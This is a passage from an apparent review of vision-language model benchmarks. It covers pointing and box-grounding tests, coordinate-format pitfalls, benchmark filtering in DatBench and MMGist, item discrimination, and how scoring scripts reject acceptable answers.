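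A robot often needs only a point to reach for something. RefSpatial-Bench has 200 items that identify a place through its spatial relations, and Where2Place has 100 items, mostly about free space where an object could go. A point is correct if it falls inside the target mask. The physical-AI audit showed that the two tests rank models so similarly that including both in a suite nearly counts the same skill twice.

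Where2Place and RefSpatial-Bench are both small. At a true score of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points for Where2Place and 7 for RefSpatial-Bench. They still separate models well because models' scores vary so widely. In the audit by Navasardyan and Davtyan, scores ranged from 7.6 to 76.0 on Where2Place and from 0.3 to 72.2 on RefSpatial-Bench.

Some of that range reflects how much training models have had in pointing. Examples in the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) show that the model's training included points from PixMo, a public image collection. A model trained to write points this way has an advantage on any pointing test over one that was not, even if both perceive images equally well.

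### Why coordinates are hard to guess

Random guessing gets a four-option question right 25% of the time, but a random point hits an object that covers 1% of the image about 1% of the time. A randomly placed box reaches an IoU of 0.5 with that object only about 0.3% of the time, even if the box is exactly the object's size.

The audit's lowest scores fit this. The lowest score was 61.0 on CV-Bench, a multiple-choice test, and 43.2 on EmbSpatial, both far above the lowest scores on the two pointing tests. World knowledge also helps less with pointing, because a model may have learned that bananas are yellow, but that doesn't tell it where they are in a particular photo.

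The text alone still helps a little in guessing the location. "Giraffe on left" places the object in the left half of the image, and a large box there will sometimes pass because RefCOCO's objects are large. Ye and colleagues found blind scores of zero on their coordinate task, but its paired images guarantee that result. RefCOCO has no such pairs, so its blind score can't be assumed to be zero without running the test.

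### Scores of general and specialised models

On GroundingME, which asks for boxes, the leading general models were Qwen3-VL-235B at 45.1% and Seed-1.6-Vision at 42.6%. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do much better.

*GroundingPI* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent comparison with a specialised model. Yu and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on boxes and points, with a reward for accurate localization. Across 34 benchmarks it averages 73.7%, while GPT-6 Astra, a much larger general model, averages 71.5%. The benchmarks include object detection, pointing, text reading, screen elements and page layout, so the average does not show which model is better at boxes and which at points. According to the paper, general models are weakest on crowded scenes and tiny objects.

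For points, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, gave models an image and a picture of a target, and asked for the centre of every copy. A point counts if it lies within half a target's width of a copy that no other point has already matched. On generated images in which each target was one and a half visual tokens wide, they measured how many targets an image could hold before recall (the share of targets found) fell to about 90%:

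| Model | Visual tokens per image | Targets per image | Previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 8,192 | 300 or more | about 130 (GPT-5.6) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4,784 | about 130 | – |
| Gemini 4 | about 1,090 | 40 or more | about 16 (Gemini 3.8) |
| Qwen3-VL | about 2,500 | about 16 | – |

"Or more" means that recall had not yet dropped on the fullest image. These counts are only a rough guide because they come from 12 images per setting and one kind of target.

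Models trained for robotics seem to have an edge on the robot-oriented pointing tests, since they were among those that fell in the ranking when the audit merged its near-duplicate tests. The published ranges combine these models with general ones, without giving a separate best score for each kind.

### Right answer, wrong place

*VISTAQA* (Nasr Azadani, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that requires a model to give both an answer and a mask of the evidence. It has 1,157 questions about photographs, driving scenes, robot workspaces, science diagrams and mathematical figures. For 314 of them, which assume something that is not in the image, the correct response is to point this out and return no mask.

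An LLM judge marks the answer as right (1) or wrong (0). For the mask score, a program pairs predicted regions with reference regions, adds up their IoUs and divides by the number of predicted or reference regions, whichever is larger. The joint score for a question, called GROVE, is

√(max(answer, 0.1) × max(mask, 0.1)).

A right answer with a perfect mask scores 1. A right answer with a useless mask, or a wrong answer with a perfect mask, scores √0.1 ≈ 0.32. A wrong answer with a useless mask scores 0.1, so a system that fails on every question still gets 10 out of 100.

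Nasr Azadani and colleagues tested VLMs trained to output masks, such as VRT-RL, and general VLMs that write a text prompt for SAM 3, which then draws the mask. *Grounding the Ungroundable* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, November 2026) added its own system, in which Qwen3.6-27B answers and draws boxes, SAM 3 turns the boxes into masks, and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B separately checks whether the question assumes something absent.

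| System | Answers | Masks | GROVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, SAM 3 and Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.8 | 52.1 | 54.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking with SAM 3 | 61.0 | 42.0 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 with SAM 3 | 62.3 | 35.0 | 39.6 |
| VRT-RL | 36.3 | 24.3 | 29.0 |

The first three systems have nearly equal answer scores. Gemini 3 has the highest of the three, but its mask score is the lowest. It scores 92.0 for masks on questions about absent things, where the correct mask is empty, but only 13.8 on the others. Its answers recognized the absence only 40.8% of the time, so it apparently often returned no mask regardless of the question. An empty mask gets full mask credit on the 27% of questions that are about absent things.

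The analysis by Ishraq and colleagues shows how often answer and evidence come apart. On the 843 questions that do have evidence in the image, counting a mask score of at least 0.5 as good evidence, their system gave:

| | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 26.3% | 30.2% |
| Wrong answer | 8.8% | 34.6% |

More than half of the right answers thus came with weak evidence, but in most of these cases the model probably marked too much rather than the wrong place. In 161 cases, it answered correctly but marked too many regions on a question with one reference region, where a single extra region limits the mask score to 0.5. The regions that did match were about as accurate as elsewhere.

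In other cases, the location is wrong. Nasr Azadani and colleagues show several systems correctly answering that some stained-glass windows are circular while marking irrelevant parts of the image. A model may have inferred the answer from the rest of the scene or from what such windows usually look like. It may also have used the right part of the image but failed to give the correct coordinates, which is a separate skill. InternVL3-14B showed a similar gap when it had to locate text in OCRBench v2.

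What counts as evidence is sometimes unclear. On a bar chart, a model might mark the printed value it read, while the reference mask covers the bar. This may be why 72% of answers about science diagrams were right, but the average mask score for those right answers was only 38.5, compared with 70.1 for driving scenes.

*DocAttriBench* (2026), a test on documents, separates the causes of location errors with three tasks: answering and locating the evidence, locating it when the prompt supplies the right answer, and locating it without writing an answer. If a model's boxes improve once it has the right answer, its location errors came partly from misunderstanding the question or the page. If they do not, the problem is more likely in finding the region or writing its coordinates.

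The separate check for absent things added 3.3 points to the new system's joint score, a little over a third of its lead over GPT-5.4 Thinking. On a development set with 150 questions about absent things, Qwen3-VL-8B detected 68 of the absences while answering, but 138 when asked only to identify what the question assumed but the image lacked. But on VistaQA, the check also rejected 110 of the 843 questions that had evidence, including 63 that the system had answered correctly.

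### Pixels, scales and the order of numbers

Models write coordinates in different ways. According to *LookAnything* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL uses pixels of the input image, while InternVL3 and InternVL3.5 use a scale from 0 to 1,000 in each direction, whatever the size of the image. Gemini models put y before x. Datasets also vary. Voxel51's *Dataset Card for RefCOCO-M* gives each box as a corner, a width and a height on a scale from 0 to 1.

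The mug's reference box can therefore take several forms. The last column gives the IoU if a script assumes that every answer is in pixels of the original image, with x first:

| Convention | The same box | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, x first | [200, 100, 400, 300] | 1.00 |
| 0 to 1,000, x first | [125, 100, 250, 300] | 0.18 |
| 0 to 1,000, y first | [100, 125, 300, 250] | 0.24 |
| Pixels of a half-size copy | [100, 50, 200, 150] | 0.00 |
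| 0 to 1, corner with width and height | [0.125, 0.1, 0.125, 0.2] | 0.00 |

All five answers locate the mug perfectly, but four fail. A script that converts the scale but doesn't swap x and y gives the y-first answer an IoU of 0.45. This score is especially misleading because it looks like the model found the mug but drew a slightly inaccurate box.

Researchers can check for a coordinate mismatch by scoring the same answers both as pixels and on a 0-to-1,000 scale. *Think Before You Locate* (2026) does this for Qwen3.5 on MedSG-Bench, a medical grounding test whose 9,630 questions do not specify a coordinate system. For the four-billion-parameter model in its reasoning mode, mIoU was 4.52 with pixels and 4.55 with the 0-to-1,000 scale, so the wrong scale did not explain the low score. A much larger problem was that only 6,368 replies contained a readable box.

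Tests also differ in how they handle invalid boxes. In *RSLiveBench-UAV* (2026), a test with aerial images, a box with its corners in the wrong order fails. The protocol in *IoU-PD* (2026) reorders the corners and clips the box to the image before scoring, for every model. In *WADE* (2026), a test about floating waste, the prompt specifies coordinates with y first on a 0-to-1,000 scale, and an unreadable reply counts as a failure. Each rule is defensible, but scores obtained under different rules are not comparable.

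Resizing causes two kinds of error. If software shrinks the image before the model gets it, answers in pixels refer to the smaller copy, as in the fourth row of the table, and someone has to scale them back. Shrinking can also make the object too small to find. In an example from Shi and colleagues, fitting a drawing of 11,236 by 7,698 pixels within a limit of 2,500 visual tokens shrinks its symbols from 74 pixels to about 13, less than half a token. Cutting the drawing into overlapping views avoids this, and in the best case their method raised recall from 0.62 to 0.90. But on a smaller drawing, one fixed recipe for cutting shrank symbols that had been large enough, and GPT-5.4's recall fell from 1.00 to 0.75. Testers who prepare the same image differently can therefore get very different scores for the same model.

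Finally, some models have never learned to write boxes, so a score near zero on a grounding test does not show whether they can find the object. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by including only commercial models with an explicit grounding ability, and Nasr Azadani and colleagues by having SAM 3 draw the masks for general models. But a score obtained with SAM 3 measures both models together, and it depends on how the general model prompts SAM 3. Ishraq and colleagues passed boxes to SAM 3 instead of text prompts, and their system scored 51.8 to GPT-5.4 Thinking's 45.5 even before they added the check for absent things. They also used a different VLM, so it is unclear how much of the lead came from the boxes.

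## Suites built by filtering existing benchmarks

Many benchmark questions are of little use for comparing models. Models can guess the answers to some without the image, some have a wrong reference answer, and others are saturated, meaning nearly all current models answer them correctly. Two teams have gone through well-known benchmarks question by question, removed these questions and grouped the rest by ability.

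DatologyAI, a company that curates training data, released DatBench in January 2026. It draws on 33 datasets and divides its questions into nine groups: charts, documents, text in scenes, mathematics and logic, spatial reasoning, grounding, counting, diagrams and tables, and general questions. The company used 27 models with one to ten billion parameters to decide which questions to keep. MMGist, released in June 2026, draws on 18 benchmarks and covers seven abilities. Its filtering also used larger commercial models.

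### Open answers in place of options

DatologyAI describes four steps in *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*. The first was to remove the answer options from questions that made sense without them and have an LLM judge compare the model's free-form answer with the reference answer. On AI2D, a set of questions about school-science diagrams, this lowered the average score of the 27 models from 77.56% to 40.53%. The model that scored highest with options dropped nearly 35 points.

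Lucky guesses explain only a small part of this drop. AI2D's questions have four options, so by the guessing formula from the first section, a score of 77.56% corresponds to solving about 70% of them. The remaining 30 points of the drop must have other causes. A model that can't name a part of a flower may still recognize the name in a list or rule out the other three options. The judge may also have rejected some acceptable answers, and some questions are probably too vague without their options.

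DatologyAI kept the answer options in three datasets. LogicVista's options are pictures. In MMBench and MME-RealWorld, a set of high-resolution images of real scenes, a model often needs the options to know what kind of answer to give. DatologyAI used circular evaluation for multiple-choice questions.

### Questions that models answer blind

In the second step, all 27 models answered the questions without the images. DatologyAI usually removed an open-answer question if even one model got it right. Multiple-choice questions had a higher limit, often six models, because some models will guess correctly. This filter removed 254,146 of 471,120 questions, or 54%. It removed 72.07% of the General group, 47.77% of mathematics, and 16.43% of diagrams and tables.

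The figure for the General group mostly describes VQA v2, which supplies 97% of the group's questions. It also depends heavily on the rule for removing questions. Ok, Kang and Lee (2026), in *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks*, built a small suite from 43 benchmarks and removed a question only if their blind models averaged at least two thirds of full marks on it. This rule removed 28% of VQA v2.

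The filter removed 27.65% of the grounding questions after 27 attempts at each. If the attempts were independent guesses, a 1.2% chance of hitting the right place each time would be enough to produce that figure. Most of the removed questions probably still test whether a model can find the object, because a model that relied on such guesses would fail nearly all of them.

The limit for multiple-choice questions has a similar problem. For questions with four options, it was a quarter of the models, rounded down to six, but random guessing is also right a quarter of the time on average. If 27 models guessed at random in a single pass, more than six would be right on about 53% of the questions, and the filter would remove those questions even though no model knew the answer. Circular evaluation largely avoids this.

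### Questions that every model failed

The third step was a quality check on questions that all 27 models got wrong, with the image. GPT-5.2 saw the image, the question and the reference answer, and judged whether the reference was wrong, the question was ambiguous or the image was too coarse. Its prompt told it to reject a question when in doubt. DatologyAI removed 3,560 of the 8,462 questions in the Spatial group this way, or 42.07%:

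| Dataset | Questions | Failed by all models | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME-RealWorld, driving | 5,004 | 2,560 | 2,198 (43.9%) |
| MME-RealWorld, video monitoring | 2,694 | 1,555 | 1,342 (49.8%) |
| RealWorldQA | 764 | 38 | 20 (2.6%) |

Almost all the removals came from MME-RealWorld, so the 42.07% removal rate does not mean that spatial tests in general are full of errors. DatologyAI attributes the high rate mainly to low resolution, but its judge more often marked the removed questions as ambiguous (92%) or as having a wrong reference answer (74%) than as needing a sharper image (50%). One question can have several of these labels.

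Outside the Spatial group, the check removed 24.3% of MMMU-Pro and 17.2% of ChartQAPro, but less than 1% of the grounding questions.

### Selection by item discrimination

In the last step, DatologyAI selected the questions that best separate strong models from weak ones. Item discrimination is a measure of how strongly success on one question goes with a high overall score. DatologyAI used the point-biserial correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between a right-or-wrong result and a continuous score:

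r = (M₁ − M₀)/s × √(p(1 − p)).

Here M₁ is the average overall score of the models that got the question right, M₀ is the average for the models that got it wrong, s is the standard deviation of all the overall scores, and p is the share of models that got it right.

Suppose four models have overall scores of 40, 50, 60 and 70, so that s is 11.2:

| Question | Model at 40 | Model at 50 | Model at 60 | Model at 70 | r |
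|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | wrong | right | right | 0.89 |
| B | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | 0.77 |
| C | right | wrong | right | wrong | −0.45 |
| D | right | right | right | right | none |

For question A, M₁ is 65, M₀ is 45 and p is 0.5, which gives 20/11.2 × 0.5 = 0.89. Question C has a negative value because weaker models did better on it, perhaps because of a quirk in the wording or a faulty reference answer. Question D is saturated, so it cannot separate these models, and neither can a question that every model fails. DatologyAI therefore reserved up to 20% of each group for questions that all 27 models failed but GPT-5.2 judged valid, to leave room for future models to improve.

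Among document questions, the top 40% by r supplied about 90% of the total discrimination (the sum of r over all questions), while a random 40% supplied less than half as much. This gap is largely built in, because the method picks the questions with the highest r and then sums those values. A better test is whether the chosen questions correctly rank models that were not used to choose them.

Ok and colleagues ran that test with 30 open models. They let half of the models choose 5% of the questions in each of 18 categories, then compared the ranking of the other half on the chosen questions with their ranking on all of them. They repeated this with 20 random splits. They also ran it once with the 15 oldest models choosing and the 15 newest taking the test:

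| Selection rule | Random halves | Old models choose, new models are ranked |
|---|---|---|
| DatBench's point-biserial rule | 0.894 | 0.854 |
| Largest variance across models | 0.906 | 0.889 |
| Ok and colleagues' own rule | 0.925 | 0.936 |

DatBench's rule worked reasonably well, but a simple measure of how much models disagree on a question did slightly better. The differences in the random-halves column are not much larger than the standard deviation between splits, which was 0.01 to 0.03. Ok and colleagues were also testing a competitor to their own method.

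The filtered questions do spread models apart. These are some of DatologyAI's scores on the General group:

| Model | Original questions | DatBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.9 | 63.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 78.6 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.3 | 56.8 |
| InternVL2-2B | 63.5 | 12.7 |

The first two models are indistinguishable on the original questions and more than ten points apart on DatBench. The two Qwen2.5-VL models swap ranks, with the larger one now ahead, as one would expect. Some of the extra spread arises because DatologyAI chose questions that separated these same models.

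The smaller set also reduces the compute needed by a factor of 13 on average. On the unfiltered data, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B took about 167 hours on an H100 graphics processor, and the standard version took about 39.

### MMGist's three filters

Yuan and colleagues kept the questions in their original form and removed about two thirds of them:

| Stage | Rule for removal | Removed | Left |
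|---|---|---|---|
| Full pool | – | – | 23,250 |
| Text only | More than 50% of blind answers right (80% for yes/no questions) | 9,465 | 13,785 |
| Saturation | More than 90% of answers with the image right | 4,954 | 8,831 |
| Review | Wrong reference, ambiguous question or unreliable scoring | 1,569 | 7,262 |

For the first filter, five models from different companies each answered every question eight times without the image. The filter removed a question only if about half of these 40 attempts succeeded, a much more lenient rule than removing it after one success among 27 models. For the second filter, 12 models ranging from lightweight to flagship each answered eight times with the image. This filter removed 74.1% of the remaining questions in CountBench, where models count objects, and none in ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual questions.

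To review the questions, Yuan and colleagues first used five rules to flag 5,477 suspicious ones, such as those that every model failed or those where most answers agreed with one another but not with the reference. Five LLM judges then assessed each flagged question independently, and again after seeing one another's verdicts. If at least three judges found a problem, human experts made the final decision.

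MMGist kept 15.7% of MMMU and 96.0% of ZeroBench. It removed most of MMMU partly because the five text-only models answered 51.2% of its questions correctly without the images, about the same as GPT-4o's blind score in the study by Brown and colleagues.

### A wider spread but almost the same order

Yuan and colleagues tested 27 models, which averaged 62.0% on the full pool and 41.7% on MMGist, but the two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.98. The top three models kept their places, and 21 of the 27 moved by at most one place. This is the strongest evidence that unfiltered benchmarks do not seriously mislead people about which model is better.

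Part of the reason, as Ok and colleagues note, is that a question every model answers correctly adds the same amount to every score, so removing it cannot change the order. Suppose all models solve the same 500 questions out of 1,000, and Model 1 solves 300 of the rest while Model 2 solves 250. Their scores are 80% and 75% on the full set, and 60% and 50% once the 500 questions that every model solves are removed. The gap has doubled, but it still comes from the same 50-question difference, so the evidence that Model 1 is better is no stronger.

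Yuan and colleagues report that filtering improved discrimination by 78%. They measure discrimination by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the models' scores divided by the mean. It rises when the mean falls, even if the models are no further apart. In their published scores, the standard deviation rose by only 20%, from 9.6 to 11.5 points. A random sample of 7,262 questions from the full pool would have a standard deviation of about 9.6 and about the same margin of error as MMGist. Filtering therefore made the test roughly a fifth more sensitive for the same number of questions.

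The larger benefit is cost. Running Qwen3.5-27B on all 18 benchmarks takes 775 GPU hours, and MMGist has 69% fewer questions.

The correlation of 0.98 is also less reassuring for models with similar scores. The 27 models range from 24% to 65% on MMGist, and almost any reasonable test would rank the extremes correctly. GPT-5 ranks fifth on the full pool, 0.4 points ahead of three other models, but eighth on MMGist, where one of those three, the open model Qwen3.6-35B, leads it by 4.3 points.

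### What the ability scores add

The filters lowered scores for some abilities much more than for others. The average score for expert knowledge, which comes from MMMU and MMMU-Pro, fell from 72.9% to 40.3%. The average for visual logic, which covers puzzles such as finding the next picture in a sequence, fell only from 31.1% to 22.5%. A profile based on the full pool would therefore greatly overstate how much better models are at expert questions than at visual puzzles.

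Yuan and colleagues emphasize that a single model can score very differently across skills. Qwen3.6-35B scores 77.2% on spatial understanding and 31.5% on visual logic, a gap of 45.7 points. Most of that gap arises because the logic questions are harder. The average model scores 60.4% on the spatial questions and 22.5% on the logic questions, so Qwen3.6-35B's gap is only about eight points wider than average.

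Comparing two models on the same questions avoids this problem. ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite has a higher average than GPT-5, but not on every ability:

| Ability | GPT-5 | Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Expert knowledge | 60.9 | 53.8 |
| Medical images | 46.6 | 39.6 |
| Science and mathematics (STEM) | 46.1 | 53.1 |
| Visual perception | 58.5 | 65.4 |
| Diagrams and text reading | 58.6 | 63.2 |
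| Spatial understanding | 63.6 | 74.8 |
| Visual logic | 25.8 | 35.1 |
| Average over abilities | 51.4 | 55.0 |

The average would mislead a hospital choosing between the two.

Open and commercial models differ in the same way. The open models with 10 to 38 billion parameters nearly match the commercial ones on diagrams and text reading (58.8% against 62.5%) but trail by 16.5 points on expert knowledge. The gap is probably smaller for the largest open models, which this group doesn't include.

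### More reasoning effort

Some commercial models let the user choose how much they reason before answering. Yuan and colleagues ran five of them at three settings. These are the averages at the lowest and highest:

| Ability | Low effort | High effort | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and mathematics (STEM) | 38.9 | 49.1 | +26.2% |
| Visual logic | 27.2 | 31.2 | +14.7% |
| Expert knowledge | 53.9 | 60.1 | +11.5% |
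| Spatial understanding | 64.6 | 66.6 | +3.1% |
| Diagrams and text reading | 64.3 | 66.2 | +3.0% |
| Medical images | 42.5 | 43.7 | +2.8% |
| Visual perception | 59.2 | 60.7 | +2.5% |

The percentage changes are relative to the low-effort score, so the 26.2% increase for STEM is a gain of 10.2 points. The three abilities that depend most on seeing gained two points or less. Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign that the quality of the visual input, rather than the amount of reasoning, limits these scores. Garre and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from professional charts.

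DatologyAI reports a sharper contrast, which it calls an overthinking penalty. It compared small models trained to reason at length with the standard versions of the same models. In relative terms, the reasoning versions scored about 37% higher on mathematics and 11% higher on charts, but 48% lower on documents and 54% lower on text in scenes. Their wrong answers averaged about 1,200 tokens, compared with about 425 for their correct ones. DatologyAI observed that the models often got stuck in unproductive loops on visual tasks they could not solve.

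DatologyAI's scores do not support a general rule that reasoning harms perception. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B scored lower than the standard version on text in scenes (26.0% compared with 54.4%) but higher on grounding, which is also a visual task (88.8% compared with 84.9%). Even the standard version did worse on text in scenes than the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B, which scored 77.9%, although the 8B model is ahead on OCRBench. Something other than reading ability must have lowered the 8B model's score on text in scenes.

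The limit on output length is one possible explanation. DatologyAI cut off every output at 4,096 tokens, and a model that is still reasoning or copying text at that point may never give its answer. Yuan and colleagues allowed 16,384 tokens and found no loss on perception. Their models were also stronger, and they changed a setting instead of comparing separately trained versions, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

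### Does reasoning come at the expense of perception?

DatologyAI also correlated its nine ability scores across 26 models. Charts and general questions correlated at 0.90, and mathematics and general questions at 0.76. Some other pairs correlated negatively, such as grounding and documents at −0.29, and mathematics and spatial reasoning at −0.19. DatologyAI suggests that current training methods may force a trade-off between high-level reasoning and accurate perception.

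The negative values are weak evidence for this. With 26 models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of −0.29 runs from about −0.61 to 0.11, which includes zero. Four Qwen2.5 models could also easily make a correlation negative, because they score below 1% on grounding but between 63% and 71% on documents, among the best scores in the study. Qwen2.5-VL writes its coordinates in pixels, so the low grounding scores are more likely due to a scale mismatch in the scoring script than to an inability to find any object. Navasardyan and Davtyan found no negative correlations among their 12 benchmarks, which included two pointing tests.

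DatologyAI's comparison of normal and blind scores has a similar weakness. The image added 60.2 points on counting and 42.3 on grounding, but only 14.9 on spatial reasoning and 13.0 on mathematics. DatologyAI concludes that models answer many questions in the last two groups from the text. For spatial reasoning this is doubtful, because most models scored below 25% even with the image, so a gain of 14.9 points is most of their score.

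### Judges that reject valid questions

A filter that removes hard but valid questions makes a test easier and hides differences between the best models. There are two reasons to think DatBench's quality check did this.

Human experts working on MMGist confirmed a fault in 27.8% of the 695 questions that all 12 of its panel models failed, while DatBench's judge rejected about 71% of the questions that its 27 models failed. Much of the difference comes from the choice of datasets, but the judge still rejected 46% on the seven that both projects used. DatBench's rate should be the lower one. Small models fail many questions that are merely hard, so faulty questions should make up a smaller share of their failures. Some questions may have become ambiguous when DatologyAI deleted their options, but the judge's instruction to reject doubtful cases probably accounts for more of the gap. DatologyAI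 knowingly accepted the risk of discarding sound questions, since it had far more than it needed.

The second reason is that newer models correctly answer many of the rejected questions. The judge rejected 24.3% of MMMU-Pro, but Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 89% on that benchmark. Even if all the model's errors were on rejected questions, it would match the reference answer on more than half of them. Luck or memorized answers could explain some of these matches, but there should not be so many if the questions had wrong reference answers or unreadable images.

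MMGist's review is more careful, but humans checked only the questions that the LLM judges had flagged, so any fault the judges missed stayed in. The five judges were also among the models evaluated, so they could have gained from the removal of questions where they disagreed with the reference answers. There is no sign that this mattered much, since the three highest-ranked models, all judges, held the same places before filtering.

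### Filters that depend on the panel

A filter based on model answers depends on which models gave them. DatBench's panel had no model above ten billion parameters. If only the strongest models of late 2026 can solve a question, all 27 panel models fail it, so its discrimination is undefined and it can enter DatBench only through the reserved 20%. GPT-6.2 Astra can probably solve many of the questions that best separate a 2-billion-parameter model from an 8-billion-parameter one. DatologyAI expects the most useful questions to change for larger models and proposes recomputing the selection regularly. Until the selection is recomputed with larger models, DatBench is better suited to developers of small models than to buyers comparing the leading ones.

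MMGist's panel included flagship models, but its saturation rule can hide a weakness that only one model has. If 11 of the 12 models always solve a question and the twelfth never does, average accuracy is 91.7% and the rule removes the question. That question may have been the most informative one in the set for a buyer considering the twelfth model.

A panel can also distort the ranking if the models in it are later evaluated on the filtered benchmark. Suppose two equally good models each solve 60 of 100 questions, with 36 solved by both. If a developer removes every question that Model 1 solved, 40 remain. Model 1 now scores 0%, and Model 2 scores 24 out of 40, or 60%. MMGist's rules are much milder because they average over several models. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the largest drop in rank, from 18th to 22nd, and was one of the five models used to determine which questions were answerable without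 the image. Its drop may be a small effect of this kind, but the other four models moved by at most two places, and two of them rose.

Readers can judge the risk only if they know which models were on the panel. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a visual perception benchmark with 2,876 questions, was also filtered to remove saturated items. The developers do not report the screening models, the threshold or the number of questions removed, and they acknowledge that the effect on the rankings is therefore unknown.

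The size of the model panel also matters. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) tests how well patterns in models' answers reveal mislabeled questions in text-only benchmarks. Accuracy held up with half the panel and declined gradually with smaller ones. Requiring questions to be more consistent with the rest of the test removed more suspicious questions but also changed the ranking.

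One way to depend less on a panel is to keep a separate set of questions for future models. Ok and colleagues collected 1,653 questions that are hard for every current model family but that some models solve. The set still separates old Qwen models from new ones, but they have not tested whether it will separate later models.

Another approach is to select questions without using any model's answers. Suzuki and Ozawa (2025), in *Resampling Benchmark for Efficient Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models*, converted the image and text of 93,996 questions from 26 benchmarks into vectors. Starting from a random question, they repeatedly added the one farthest from all those already chosen, to cover as many kinds of question as possible. The ranking of 27 models on 1,000 questions chosen this way correlated at 0.969 with their average rank over all 26 benchmarks, compared with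 0.836 for 1,000 random questions. The method does not check for wrong reference answers or for questions that models can answer without seeing the image. It also depends on the variety of the source material, since the correlation was only 0.726 when they drew the questions from the 13 benchmarks that tracked the average ranking least well.

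## Experiments that change only the prompt or the scoring

An experimenter can keep every question, image and reference answer in a benchmark and change only the scoring or the prompt. Rescoring applies a new marking rule to answers the model has already given. Reprompting makes the model answer again after a small change to the prompt's wording or layout. Because the model and images stay the same, a change in score in either case cannot come from a difference in visual ability.

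### Right answers that a script rejects

A model gets a photograph of a jet on a runway and the question "What airline is this?" It answers "Air France", but the scoring script gives it no credit because the reference answer is "Airfrance". The example comes from the July 2026 study of short-answer scoring by Ye and colleagues (a different team from the one that trained models on gray canvases), which measured how often this happens.

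Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered every question in six benchmarks, more than 41,000 in total. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered samples of 200 or 500 questions per benchmark. The official scripts rejected over 37,000 answers. An LLM judge then compared each rejected answer with the references, without seeing the image, and decided whether it was acceptable.

People checked the judge on 570 of these answers. They agreed with 97.6% of its acceptances, and it accepted 95.5% of the answers they considered acceptable. A second judge from another company gave the same verdict on 89.5% of all the rejected answers. The two judges accepted 31.5% and 33.7% overall, and their acceptance rates on individual benchmarks were almost perfectly correlated.

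These are the results for the four open models. The last column gives the smallest gap in official score between two models that are next to each other in the ranking:

| Benchmark | Average official score | Rejected answers that were acceptable | Average correction (points) | Smallest gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-VQA (text in photographs) | 75.5 | 28–48% | +9.2 | 1.4 |
| TextVQA | 81.9 | 21–32% | +4.9 | 0.3 |
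| ChartQA, human-written | 68.7 | 7–14% | +2.8 | 0.7 |
| InfographicVQA | 69.6 | 7–9% | +2.5 | 4.4 |
| DocVQA | 91.6 | 19–46% | +2.4 | 0.5 |
| ChartQA, machine-written | 92.0 | 0–4% | +0.2 | 0.5 |

On ST-VQA, 48% of the InternVL3-8B answers marked wrong were acceptable. A developer who reads through all the answers marked wrong to decide what to fix would spend almost half the time on acceptable ones.

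The corrections were often larger than the gaps between models, but they hardly changed the ranking. Two adjacent models swapped places on TextVQA and two on DocVQA, and their corrected scores were only 0.1 and 0.2 points apart, respectively.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained about as much as the open models on ST-VQA and TextVQA. On the machine-written chart questions, about 30% of their rejected answers were acceptable, a much higher share than for the open models. But the two samples contain only 7 and 23 rejected answers, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

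The audit covers only rejected answers, so it can raise a score but never lower it. Scripts also accept some wrong answers, such as "Newark" for "New York" under ANLS, and the audit did not subtract those. The size of the correction depends on how strict the official rule is. ANLS, which Biten and colleagues introduced with ST-VQA, would give "Air France" about 0.9. Ye and colleagues mention ANLS only for DocVQA and InfographicVQA, so they probably scored ST-VQA with a stricter rule, which would explain part of the large correction on ST-VQA.

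### Names and lists lose more than numbers

Ye and colleagues sorted the answers into four main types. The last column gives the share of rejected answers of each type that the judge accepted:

| Answer type | Reference | Rejected output | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | Austria, Chile | Austria and Chile | 39.2% |
| Text read from the image | SEPTRA | SEPTRA Suspension | 36.4% |
| Codes | C-5 | The women's gym is located in C-5. | 21.4% |
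| Numbers, dates, yes/no | 7 | there are seven sources | 21.1% |

The type of answer helps explain the differences between benchmarks, because there are fewer ways to write a number than to report what a sign says. The answer is a number, date or yes/no for 86% of the machine-written chart questions, while 47% of TextVQA's answers are text read from the image.

Answer type is only part of the explanation. If it were all that mattered, about a fifth of the rejected answers to machine-written chart questions would be acceptable, instead of 0–4%. Ye and colleagues report that the benchmark an answer belongs to explains 5.0% of the variance in the judge's verdicts, a simple split between numbers and text explains 3.3%, and their own answer types explain 2.4%. All three shares are small, but how carefully a benchmark's designers listed acceptable answers seems to matter at least as much as answer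 type.

Their attempt at an automatic repair supports the same conclusion. A script that stripped unnecessary words from the models' outputs raised the official scores by 0.26 points on average. Adding other accepted forms of the reference answers raised them by 1.06 points, and doing both raised them by 1.34. Even with both changes, the repair recovered only 17% of the acceptable answers that the official scripts had rejected. Recognizing the rest requires a method that can handle paraphrases, such as an LLM judge.

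### The same question in slightly different words

Ye and colleagues also reran the open models with seven harmless variations of the prompt. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's scores changed far more than the others'. With the original prompt, it scored 84.3% on TextVQA. Its score fell to 25.8% when the instruction ended with "Provide a brief, exact answer", because the model wrote long answers that the scoring script rejected. It rose to 89.2% when the prompt was just the question followed by "Give only the final short answer".

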